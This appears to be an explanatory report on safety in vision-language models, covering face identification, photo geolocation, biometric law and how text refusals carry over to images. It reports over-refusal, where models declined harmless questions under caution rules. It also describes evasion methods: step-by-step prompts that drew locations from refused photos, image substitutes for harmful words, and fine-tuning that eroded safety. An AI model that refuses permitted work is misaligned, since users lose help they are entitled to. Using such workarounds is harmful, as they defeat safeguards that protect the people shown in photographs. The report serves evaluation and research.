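Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, explained that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but no other employees. It was therefore much less comprehensive than Clearview AI and PimEyes, which are tools for finding faces on the internet. OpenAI still had several worries:

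- Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, so the feature could cause legal trouble.
- The model might comment on a person's gender or emotional state.
- It might invent a name, especially for someone on the edge of fame. Agarwal said that it could confuse one well-known technology executive with another.

Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that OpenAI had already found gender and age bias in CLIP, the model whose encoder LLaVA uses. Microsoft also took precautions, and some users who uploaded pictures to Bing Chat received a message that a privacy blur was hiding the faces.

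On 18 September, Be My Eyes responded to its users' complaints in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The organisation asked for basic descriptions of faces, without which blind people had difficulty checking their own appearance or enjoying family photographs. It treated identification as a separate request, though the argument had tended to combine the two, and accepted that identification raised legal questions that would take longer to resolve.

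OpenAI largely accepted this distinction in the system card it published a week later. It was designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes product describe faces and people without naming them. It had trained GPT-4V in general to refuse requests for people's identities, sensitive traits or ungrounded inferences about them. OpenAI called its approach to ungrounded inferences conservative and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk situations. It also hoped to find a way to let blind users identify people someday.

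### What OpenAI's tests on people measured

| Test | Source of the images or requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Public figures from CelebA, Celebrity Faces in the Wild and a set of photographs of members of Congress; employees as private and semi-private individuals | Refused more than 98% of the time; accuracy steered to 0% |
| Recognising race, gender and age | FairFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild and similar public collections | Similar accuracy for all three traits |
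| Ungrounded inference | Not specified for the test; training examples came from red-teaming | 100% refused after training |

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. In its accuracy tests, the model had to choose from five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-4V scored 0% mostly because it refused to answer. Failure to recognise the faces would not by itself explain a score so far below chance.

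The 100% result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI did not give the number of requests. If a model refuses all n requests in a random sample, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the model refused all 100 test requests, it could still answer up to about 3% of such requests in general. With 1,000 test requests, the limit falls to 0.3%. These limits hold only if the test requests resemble what users ask. If OpenAI drew them from the same red-teaming campaigns as the training examples, the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles wording nobody had thought of.

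A refusal rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model that declined every question about a person would score 100%. GPT-4V did decline some harmless questions, including the one about who was wearing shorts in Wu and colleagues' test. A separate measure of refusal style, which counted only concise refusals as correct, rose from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

When red-teamers asked earlier versions of the model to choose between options and explain the choice, the explanations often contained stereotypes. When they asked for advice for a woman in a photograph, the model focused on her weight and body positivity. The launch version declined such requests.

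Refusals also affected ordinary use. In a sample of requests from more than a thousand early testers, 20% asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including questions such as "who is this?" People ask that question for many reasons, and a refusal is the same whatever the reason.

OpenAI's later tests on voices measured both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. The released version of GPT-4o refused to identify a speaker in 98% of the cases where it should have refused, and answered in 83% of the cases where it should have answered, as with a famous quotation. The two figures together are more informative than a refusal rate alone, which would not show how often the model declined acceptable requests.

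### Why a refusal does not remove the capability

Refusal training mainly changes which replies a model gives. The chance that a user gets a correct name can be written as

P(correct name) = P(model answers) × P(name is correct | model answers)

Suppose a model would correctly name 80% of a set of celebrities if it always answered. After training that makes it answer only 2% of the time, it would correctly name 1.6% of them, even if it could still recognize them as well as before. A new prompt, further training or a different policy for another product could increase how often it answers.

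OpenAI planned to let Be My Eyes describe faces while the general model refused most questions about people's traits, although both used GPT-4V.

The best measurements of the difference come from location questions. An expanded version of *Doxing via the Lens*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced DoxBench, a collection of 500 photographs. GPT-4o gave a checkable location for only 13% of them. When the researchers asked it to list visual clues step by step before naming a place, it gave a checkable location for 74% of the pictures it had left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 kilometres. Non-experts recruited online had a median error of 37 kilometres on the whole collection.

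Some of the original non-answers may have been vague replies rather than refusals. In either case, the model was able to answer, and a harmless-looking instruction was enough to make it do so.

### Refusing and equal access

One reason to refuse to identify people in photographs is that the person shown is usually not the user and has not agreed to be identified. A face is also visible to strangers and very hard to change. If a popular assistant identified people from their faces, anyone with a phone could learn who had attended a protest, a clinic or a support group. The developer cannot reliably tell a friend's request from a stalker's, so it has the assistant refuse both.

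Specialised face-search tools take some effort to find and use, and an assistant that people already use every day would remove that effort if it identified people in photographs. The strongest objection to having the assistant refuse is that one assistant's refusal protects people very little, because face-search tools already existed in 2023 and GPT-4V recognised mostly public figures, though later models might not share that limit.

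The argument from equal access starts from the fact that sighted people can see what others look like in public and what they themselves look like in a mirror. An assistant that withholds these details from blind people leaves them at a disadvantage that the technology could reduce. The system card quotes one tester who was grateful for descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

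The best reply is that sighted people can recognise those they already know, but can't learn a stranger's name by looking. Equal access therefore supports describing faces and perhaps recognising friends, but not naming everyone in a crowd. Descriptions can also be wrong. The tool once confidently described nonexistent buttons on a remote control to Mosen.

This risk of error is a reason to word descriptions cautiously and to give users access to a human helper, as Be My Eyes already did. It is a weak reason to withhold descriptions altogether, because users would then have no information. A narrower identification feature could compare a face only with photographs of friends who had agreed to it. OpenAI's 2023 rule would have blocked that too, because it also covered requests to compare two photographs.

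### Policies since the release

OpenAI relaxed its approach to inferring personal traits in 2024, at least for voice. GPT-4o refuses to judge how intelligent a speaker is, but it gives a qualified answer about accent, such as that the person sounds British. It gave the right kind of response 84% of the time, up from 60% for an early version. Distinguishing between cases is harder for a model than refusing them all, but it lets users get more answers.

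Published policies still treat naming people and describing images differently. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid facial-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and forbid inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's developer documentation has stated that Claude will refuse to name people in images, while describing a picture remains an ordinary use. In 2023, OpenAI asked whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should receive special consideration. Neither company's set of rules addresses the question about blind users.

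Rules of this kind do not measure how a model behaves. The 98% refusal rate is for GPT-4V and is not evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 responds to a photograph of a face.

### Geolocation from the city to the street

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's geolocation on public datasets, including images from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture comes from. The system card reports that in most cases the model did not identify a location more precise than the city. OpenAI concluded that a user was less likely to find someone's precise location "via the model alone". It did not publish an error distance or a success rate.

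In 2023, Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available material, tested Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard and formed a similar impression. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Bing copied the strategies of human investigators but could not locate images on its own. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, who by April 2025 considered the latest models dramatically better than those of 2023 but still recommended checking every answer.

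In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 50 scenes from Google Maps with people in front of private homes in the United States, and asked OpenAI's o3 where each one was. Its answer was within one mile in 60% of cases and within five miles in 84%. The most common clues were street layout and front-yard design, which many people would not think to hide.

The 60% figure comes from 50 photographs, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The researchers also tried several prompts, four by one count, and kept the most accurate answer for each photograph. A real stalker would not know which answer was best. If there were four prompts, the average success rate of a single prompt could have been anywhere from 15% to 60%. The photographs came from Google's street imagery, which may resemble training data more closely than ordinary snapshots do.

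Knowing a location to within one mile is also usually not enough to find a single house without more work or another clue. A circle with a one-mile radius covers about 8.1 square kilometres, which in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre would contain roughly 40,000 people.

The expanded study dealt with part of the problem by using photographs the researchers had taken themselves. They also included a stricter measure based on Californian privacy law, which treats a location as precise if it falls within a radius of 1,850 feet, or about 560 metres. Some of the results, for a single guess per photograph, were:

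| | Gave a checkable location | Median error when they did | Met the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |

GPT-4o appears to be the most accurate, but only because it answered so few questions, presumably the easiest ones. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, answered more than six times as many, so GPT-4o's frequent refusals to locate photographs did not carry over to the later model. The best models met the stricter measure about three times as often as non-experts, but missed it on at least four photographs out of five.

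Hiding details gave limited protection. When Luo and colleagues covered the steel cross in a photograph of a church in Suzhou, o3 could name only the city, not the church. In other pictures, enough clues remained for an accurate answer. Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that screens inputs for harmful content, consistently labelled the location requests safe. Instructions in the prompt blocked some harmless questions while letting risky ones through.

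Newer models have not always been better at locating photographs. In June 2025 Bellingcat tried 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Bellingcat repeated the test in August on the 20 photographs it had not published. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its Thinking and Pro modes, although Bellingcat tried Pro on only five of the hardest pictures. GPT-5 Thinking placed one city street in the wrong country, while o4-mini-high had named the street. Google's AI Mode did best overall and was the only system to recognise the Dutch resort of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes.

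DoxBench does not show the same decline. GPT-5 had a smaller median error on it than o3 and o4-mini, and met the stricter measure more often than either. The two tests used different photographs, and Bellingcat used the ChatGPT subscription while Luo and colleagues used the API with a fixed reasoning setting. A few bad answers can also change a ranking based on 20 photographs. The safest conclusion is that a newer model can do worse in a particular product, so results, good or bad, may not hold for the next release.

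In September 2026, Anthropic claimed in research on military intelligence, where locating a target is a normal step, that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* reports a test on 6,000 photographs and compares the models with GeoGuessr players. The players' results come from a 2024 study, so they and the models may not have been tested on the same photographs. The test photographs are also from a public collection, so some could have been in the models' training data.

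Bellingcat tested the claim in October with 52 photographs that nobody had published online, many of them harder than before. Postma and Ramalho (2026) report in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot. Several models placed at least ten within one kilometre, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

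The two assessments fit together because they reward different things. GeoGuessr awards points roughly according to

score = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,493)

where d is the error in kilometres. An error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points and an error of five kilometres earns 4,983, which is almost the same. For someone trying to find a house, the difference is enormous. Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score on which cutting the error from five kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50.

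In this test, a commercial tool called GeoSeer refused four photographs and a Mistral model refused one, while Postma and Ramalho mention no refusals by the Claude, ChatGPT or Grok models. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had given a checkable location for fewer than a quarter of the DoxBench pictures. The two tests used different photographs and prompts, but assistants evidently answer many requests of this kind. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online*, from August 2026, describes a small-scale example in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all recognised the Strand in London but could name only the country for an almost empty Russian road.

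Even if every large company made its assistant refuse to locate photographs, other tools would remain. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Find Your Location Using A Photo Without GPS Data, Tags?* reports a McAfee study of 21,236 travel pictures. Of two models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 named the right city and country in 87% of the pictures and Qwen 3 VL in 91%. Ordinary snapshots may be harder to locate, because travel pictures often contain landmarks. McAfee also sells protection against online threats, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. *Pinpoint* (2026) describes a system that needs no chatbot and instead retrieves similar images from a large index of internet photographs and street views, then reranks them to choose a location.

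Models can also reach the correct location through poor reasoning. Centrum.cz's *AI dokáže z jediné fotky zjistit, kde bydlíte nebo pracujete* mentions a 2026 study in which even the strongest models sometimes described clues that were not in the photograph. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a case where one wrong conclusion led to another, and Grok labelled a picture from Spain as floods in Venice. Investigators who rely on the explanation could search the wrong country. A stalker who trusts a wrong answer could turn up at the home of someone unconnected with the photograph.

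OpenAI's 2023 statement was plausible for GPT-4V, working alone, on the pictures OpenAI tested. Within two years, users had stronger models that could enlarge parts of an image and search the web. A finding about geolocation needs a date, a model version and a list of available tools, and the developer has to repeat the test when the model or its tools change.

### Biometric and privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to tell people in writing what biometric data they will collect and why, and to obtain their written release first. The Act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs themselves. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Since 2024, repeated collection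 of the same person's data by the same method counts as a single violation for damages.

A vision-language model converts a photograph into vectors, and it is unclear when that counts as scanning a face under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical representations of faces fall outside the Act if they cannot identify anyone. On that reading, whether the Act applies depends partly on what a system can do. If a model's vectors are good enough to recognise people, the company could find it hard to rely only on the model's refusals to identify them.

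Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data when specific technical processing allows or confirms the person's unique identification. The regulation forbids processing biometric data for that purpose unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The same protection covers data revealing racial origin or health, so it can apply to some of the traits a model attributes to a person, even if the model never names them. A location connected to an identifiable person is also personal data. The regulation generally exempts someone sorting family pictures at home, but it still applies to the company that provides the tool.

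Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The Act's explanatory text does not count detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. It is therefore safer for a description written for a blind user to say that a person is smiling than that they are happy.

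Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories using biometric data. The Act bans it when the aim is to deduce race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Age and gender are not on that list, though OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse most requests about them. The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. If the police used a model's answer to "Who is more dangerous?", that could come close to the last ban.

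The AI Act has no comparable ban on geolocation. California's law gives special protection to precise location data, but its definition refers to data "derived from a device", which may not cover a guess based on the shape of a front yard. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that most people do not know common AI tools can locate their pictures even after they remove the GPS data. It adds that people may become more reluctant to speak or assemble freely if any photograph could reveal where they were.

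## Whether refusals and filters built for text hold for images

OpenAI wrote new rules for requests about faces. For most other harmful requests, such as those for illicit advice or hateful writing, it already had refusal training and filters that worked on text. A safeguard carries over to images if it works equally well when the same meaning arrives as a picture. The most direct test sends a model the same disallowed requests in both forms and compares the results:

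carry-over gap = refusal rate on text − refusal rate on images

A model that refuses nothing in either form also has a gap of zero, so the gap needs the two rates beside it.

Research published in 2023 found that image input could weaken refusals that a model had learned from text. One likely reason is that this training adjusts the model's replies to word tokens, while a picture of the same content reaches the language model as image tokens from a separate encoder. The refusal carries over only to the extent that the model treats the word and image tokens as having the same meaning.

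### Words, objects and combinations

The harmful meaning can be in three places:

- The image contains the harmful words, as in a photograph of a handwritten request for illicit advice.
- The image depicts the harmful thing, such as an extremist emblem or a scene of graphic violence.
- The image and the text are each harmless, but harmful together. A photograph of two cleaning products is harmless, and so is the question "Can I mix these?" If the products react dangerously, a cheerful yes could injure the user.

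Each case needs a different safeguard:

| Safeguard | Harmful words in the image | Harmful thing in the image | Harm from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the typed message | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Filter on text read from the image | Can catch it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Filter on what the picture shows | Only if it also reads text | Can catch it | Misses it |
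| Model or filter that interprets both together | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

Stricter settings would not solve the third case. If a system scores the text and the image separately, it blocks the pair when

max(s(text), s(image)) > t

where s is the harm score and t is the threshold. Both scores are low for the cleaning products. To block that pair, the developer would have to lower t until the system also blocked ordinary pictures of cleaning products. The system needs a single score for the pair.

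Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* that existing models handle some explicit threats well but give unsafe responses in 30% to over 64% of cases where the risk appears only when image and text are combined. In many such cases the user means no harm, and a warning is more useful than a refusal.

### Symbols with two meanings and misleading photographs

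The meaning of some images depends on the setting. When OpenAI's red-teamers showed GPT-4V the Templar Cross, it gave the historical meaning but did not mention that hate groups in the United States have adopted the symbol. Refusing every request about the cross would turn away history students, but a model that knew only the historical meaning might help someone praise an extremist group.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but was less reliable with obscure names and with symbols. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hateful figures or groups when a user showed it a picture of them without naming them. OpenAI added refusals for some obviously harmful cases, but not all.

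The model may behave this way because it doesn't know what a symbol means, or because it knows and complies anyway. Only in the second case has a refusal built for text failed to carry over to images. A tester can tell the two apart by first asking the model to explain the symbol. Missing knowledge probably explains some of the failures, because GPT-4V also had trouble with obscure names in plain text.

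Misleading photographs are even harder to catch. A genuine picture of a flood can deceive people if the caption gives the wrong town or year. The picture breaks no rule, and the caption might be true of another picture. Catching the mismatch requires knowing where or when the picture was taken, and neither the picture nor the caption provides that information.

OpenAI cited research in which people were more likely to believe statements, true or false, when a picture accompanied them, and falsely remembered made-up headlines that came with a photograph. GPT-4V could write text to suit an image. It recognised disinformation inconsistently, which may have depended on how well known and recent the false claim was. OpenAI advised against using it to check whether something was true.

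Refusals are a poor way to prevent misleading captions, because an honest request for a caption can look exactly like a dishonest one. OpenAI's account suggests judging the risk by circumstances outside the conversation, including who is using the model, how widely the result will circulate, and whether generated images carry a watermark or another record of their origin.

### How OpenAI extended its text safeguards in 2023

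OpenAI began with the tests it had used for GPT-4, including requests for encouragement to self-harm and for erotic or violent material. It replaced up to two words in each request with pictures, which it called image synonyms. A picture of a knife, for example, could replace "kill". The rest of the request stayed the same, so OpenAI could check whether pictures offered an easy way around the text safeguards.

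It built extra training data for illicit requests in a similar way:

1. GPT-4 chose the two most harmful short phrases in each text request.
2. OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web.
3. People reviewed the results and removed those that had lost the original meaning or were of low quality.
4. OpenAI combined the requests with various system messages (standing instructions to the model), so that the refusal would not depend on one set of instructions.

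The training concentrated on requests whose text and image were harmless separately but harmful together.

OpenAI also added filters outside the model. An optical character recognition tool extracted the text from each image, and the existing text filter scored it. A separate system, modelled on one for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, detected explicit uploads. The text filter continued to check what users typed and what the model wrote.

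Extracting the words from an image is an easy way to apply an existing text filter to it, but any mistakes in the extraction carry over to the filter. The filter also receives the words without their setting, so it may flag the words on a protest banner as threatening even if the user photographed the banner to report it.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4V refused disallowed text requests as reliably as the language model it was built on. This is good evidence that adding vision did not weaken the existing refusals, but it does not show that they carried over to images. To test that, OpenAI used screenshots of a set of text requests. The model and its refusal system together met the company's target of refusing 100% of them, but screenshots cover only the first of the three cases.

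### What a 97.2% refusal rate means

After the additional training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of the test requests for illicit advice. Its refusal-style score, which counts only concise refusals, rose from 44.4% to 72.2%. If OpenAI calculated both figures from the same requests, the model refused another 25% of them in a longer or otherwise incorrect style.

OpenAI did not publish the number of requests, but the three percentages match 16, 26 and 35 out of 36 after rounding, so the test may have used only 36 requests, or a multiple of 36. If it used 36, the headline result would mean one failure, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 14.5%.

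Even a precise average over a fixed test set would not show the risk from a user who keeps trying. If each request has a 2.8% chance of getting an answer, independently of earlier attempts, the formula for repeated attempts used earlier gives a 51% chance of at least one answer in 25 attempts and a 94% chance in 100.

The same average would also result if 28 of 1,000 requests always got an answer and the other 972 never did. Repeating a refused request would then achieve nothing, but someone who wanted one of the 28 answers would get it on the first try. Real users can also change a request after a refusal, while the test requests stay the same. The average also counts every failure equally, whether the answer was useless or dangerous.

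OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure better suited to persistent attacks. An automated tester adapts to the model's replies over a conversation, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score therefore falls as n rises, unless the model withstands every attempt.

### Benchmarks whose text gives the danger away

A test of image safety can measure text refusals instead. If the typed question already names the crime, a model can refuse without using the picture, much as it can answer some exam questions without the diagram. VLSBench, a 2025 benchmark, tries to prevent this. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes VLSBench as controlling for risky information that the text exposes.

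The no-image baseline is also useful for evaluating refusals. If a model refuses 95% of a benchmark's unsafe requests with the images and 90% without them, a model that cannot process images could score nearly as well. OpenAI reduced this problem by replacing the most harmful phrases with pictures, but few people write requests that way. If OpenAI made its test requests in the same way as its training examples, the 97.2% refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary photographs with ordinary questions.

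Li and Liu test whether a model relies on the evidence in an input by changing that evidence. Their benchmark has 1,181 combinations of image and text, each labelled with the right response: answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. It also has 2,452 altered versions, most of which change the user's words, the writing in the image or a single object. If an edit removes the danger, the model should become less cautious.

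They tested eleven models, six of which appear here:

| Model | Treated an unsafe request as safe | Chose the right level of caution | Was cautious, then relaxed once the danger was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.7% | 41.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.0% | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.7% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 61.1% | 31.0% | 35.6% |
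| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.7% | 27.6% | 30.4% |

The last column combines two abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was cautious about 77.9% of the dangerous originals and relaxed in 74.9% of those cases, which gives 58.4%. Doubao recognised only 37.0% of the dangers, though it relaxed in 96.4% of those cases.

Li and Liu also asked each model to report the relevant evidence in the text and in the image, and how the two combined to create a risk. The models averaged about 71 out of 100 for each kind of evidence but only 43.6 for the relation between them. This fits the idea that harm from the combination of text and image is the hardest case. Li and Liu acknowledge that these reports may not reveal what caused a model's reply.

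Of all the responses judged, 29.8% were right but explained the evidence incompletely or wrongly, and only 9.8% were right and explained it well. Some models had the opposite problem. Doubao chose the right level of caution 51.1% of the time when asked for a safety report, but only 31.0% of the time in normal conversation. It evidently detected some of the dangers but answered as if they were absent.

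### Over-refusal on images

Claude Opus 4.6 let through the fewest unsafe requests, but Li and Liu's judge classed 29.6% of its results as over-refusal, meaning that the model refused a request it should have answered. The figure for all eleven models together was 7.9%. Qwen3-VL-4B treated more unsafe requests as safe than Claude did, but it chose the right level of caution more often overall.

A safety score can rise while the model becomes less useful. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B existing notes on what the user intended, along with the image and the request. The average safety score rose from 1.63 to 1.77, on a scale from −3 to 3. But the share of replies that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

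The notes often assumed bad motives that neither the image nor the text supported. Deng and colleagues wrote new ones that recorded only visible evidence, its connection to the request and any plausible innocent explanation. With these, 12.1% of replies opened with a refusal and 41.7% were both safe and helpful. Notes of the same kind taken from other requests did not help, so their content mattered as well as their style. The sample was probably small, since all the published success rates are consistent with 60 graded replies. If that was the sample size, the two sets of notes produced seven and 25 successes.

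Deng and colleagues then used the better notes to train a model that would not need them. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, received the notes, while the copy in training, the student, received only the image and the request. The student wrote a reply, and the teacher calculated how likely it considered each possible next token at every point. Training reduced the difference between their predictions:

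loss = average over tokens of Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. With 1,447 safety examples, the share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5% on two benchmarks combined, but nearly half were still unsafe, unhelpful or both.

General instructions to be careful can also make a model decline harmless questions. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three open models to abstain if an answer was uncertain, unsupported or not clearly visible. They used 2,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, VQAv2, GQA and POPE. Qwen3-VL-8B had answered everything under the usual instructions, but now declined 32%, 28% and 56% of the questions. LLaVA-v1.6 declined between 3% and 13%. (The paper prints these values as 0.32, 0.03 and so on and calls them percentages, but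 0.03% of 2,000 would be less than one question, so they must be fractions.)

Some of these abstentions may have been sensible, because the models' usual answers were not always right. To find out whether the models had stopped using the image, Gupta and Chakraborty compared the score for the first token of each reply with and without damage to the image:

visual influence = score with the clean image − score with the damaged image

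When models abstained, the image still influenced their replies. This alone is limited evidence that a model had the answer, because the first token of an abstention is already part of the abstention. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers suppressed the pattern of internal activations associated with declining, the models went back to answering from the image.

### How automatic graders define a safe answer

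Most safety benchmarks use another model as a grader, and graders follow different rules. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) prints instructions that require a model to refuse whenever the image and request together are labeled "unsafe", and that count anything short of a clear refusal as a violation. OpenAI's graders check whether the reply contains disallowed material. Li and Liu's grader distinguishes four levels of caution.

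If the benchmark labels the photograph of the cleaning products unsafe, the reply "No, never mix these, because the fumes can poison you" would fail under the first rule and pass under OpenAI's. It would pass under Li and Liu's if the label called for a warning. The same model replies could therefore get a different score under each rule.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a move away from training models mainly to comply or refuse, and towards safe completions, which help as far as the safety policy allows. OpenAI argues that a strict choice between complying and refusing works badly when the user's intention is unclear. A safe partial answer would have failed the 2023 refusal test but passes the newer ones, so the 97.2% from 2023 and OpenAI's current scores measure different things.

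Studies also need a rule for counting errors and blocked requests. Li and Liu excluded cases where a company's service didn't return all the required answers, leaving 1,056 of the 1,181 cases for Claude and 1,032 for Gemini. If filters caused some of these failures, the results understate the protection users receive. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of four image-editing systems, counts both refusals and persistent errors as blocks. This includes requests stopped by filters, but may also count ordinary technical faults as protection.

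Li and Liu compared their grader, GPT-5.4, with people on 200 results. They agreed on the level of caution in 92.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

and came to 0.89, which is high. Agreement was lower on where the danger came from (88.0%) and on the quality of the evidence (84.3%). But GPT-5.4 never received the original images, only the answers and the benchmark's notes, and it had helped to write those notes. If it misread a picture while writing the notes, it would repeat the mistake as a grader. Human review of uncertain cases reduces this risk without removing it.

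### Image-safety scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now tests image input with disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. On this test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 generally did slightly better than o3, and the faster version did as well as GPT-4o or slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures for several later models. The table shows the share of replies that were not unsafe, with GPT-5.6 Sol's results on difficult text requests for comparison:

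| Category | GPT-5.1, images | GPT-5.4, images | GPT-5.5, images | GPT-5.6 Sol, images | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Erotic or sexual content | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 94.8% |

The image scores are higher than the text scores in every category, but this does not show that safeguards work better on images, because OpenAI built the text test around cases that its earlier models had handled badly. Measuring how well safeguards carry over from text to images would require testing the same requests in both forms.

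OpenAI states that the small declines are not statistically significant. On extremism, the score fell from 99.5% for GPT-5.4 to 97.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means failures rose from five to 25 per 1,000 requests. If OpenAI includes this decline among the insignificant ones, the category probably contains at most a few hundred requests, too few to detect a change that would matter to a service with millions of users. The image table also has no category for illicit advice, the subject of the 97.2% result in 2023.

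GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same image tests. It scored lower on hate, but OpenAI did not find the difference significant, and Sol's score of 99.9% left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. The image tests contain only disallowed requests, so they can't show whether Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests that include images.

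Li and Liu's failure rates of 21% to 68% are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.1% to 2.5%. Li and Liu tested eleven models, none from OpenAI, and they also counted a cautious answer as a failure where the benchmark called for a warning. OpenAI chose its own requests and applied its own policy. Its low figures are good evidence that current OpenAI models decline most plainly disallowed requests with images. Li and Liu's figures are better evidence of how models behave when they have to work out the danger themselves.

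Neither set of figures estimates how often unsafe replies to images occur in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates this for text by having a new model answer the last message in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. The sample left out conversations with images or other media.

We can also learn little about filters from these scores, because OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards. In sensitive areas, GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. By then the model has combined the image and the text, so such a classifier could in principle detect harm that filters miss when they check each input separately. Testing matched requests in text and image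 form would show whether it detects harm equally well in both.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* separates the two layers by sending the same 5,940 inputs to Alibaba's commercial image editor and to the open model it is based on. Any difference in blocking should come mainly from the company's service. A filter enforces only the rules its developer gave it, which may be why Llama Guard 4 let through the requests to locate private homes.

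A text-only safety test can miss damage that appears when the model receives images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 pairs of face photographs and racist replies. They then asked it 150 unrelated text questions and 250 questions about everyday photographs. An automatic judge scored harmful behaviour from 0 to 100, using the worst of three replies to each question. The average score was 41.2 on text and 70.7 with images.

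The difference was most striking after a lighter form of the training that adjusted fewer parameters. The model then scored only 1.2 on text but 39.1 with images, so a developer who tested only text would have found almost nothing wrong. The harmful training caused the problem, since the original model had scored 1.4 with images.

The text and image questions were different, which weakens the comparison, and the harmful training examples all included photographs, so the image test resembled the training more closely than the text test did. The paper also gives the same score, 39.12, and the same margin of error for a separate experiment in which 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two results may be a copying error. The study tested one small model that had been deliberately trained on harmful examples, and it cannot show how large the gap is in a commercial model.

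## Whether image input adds to dangerous capabilities

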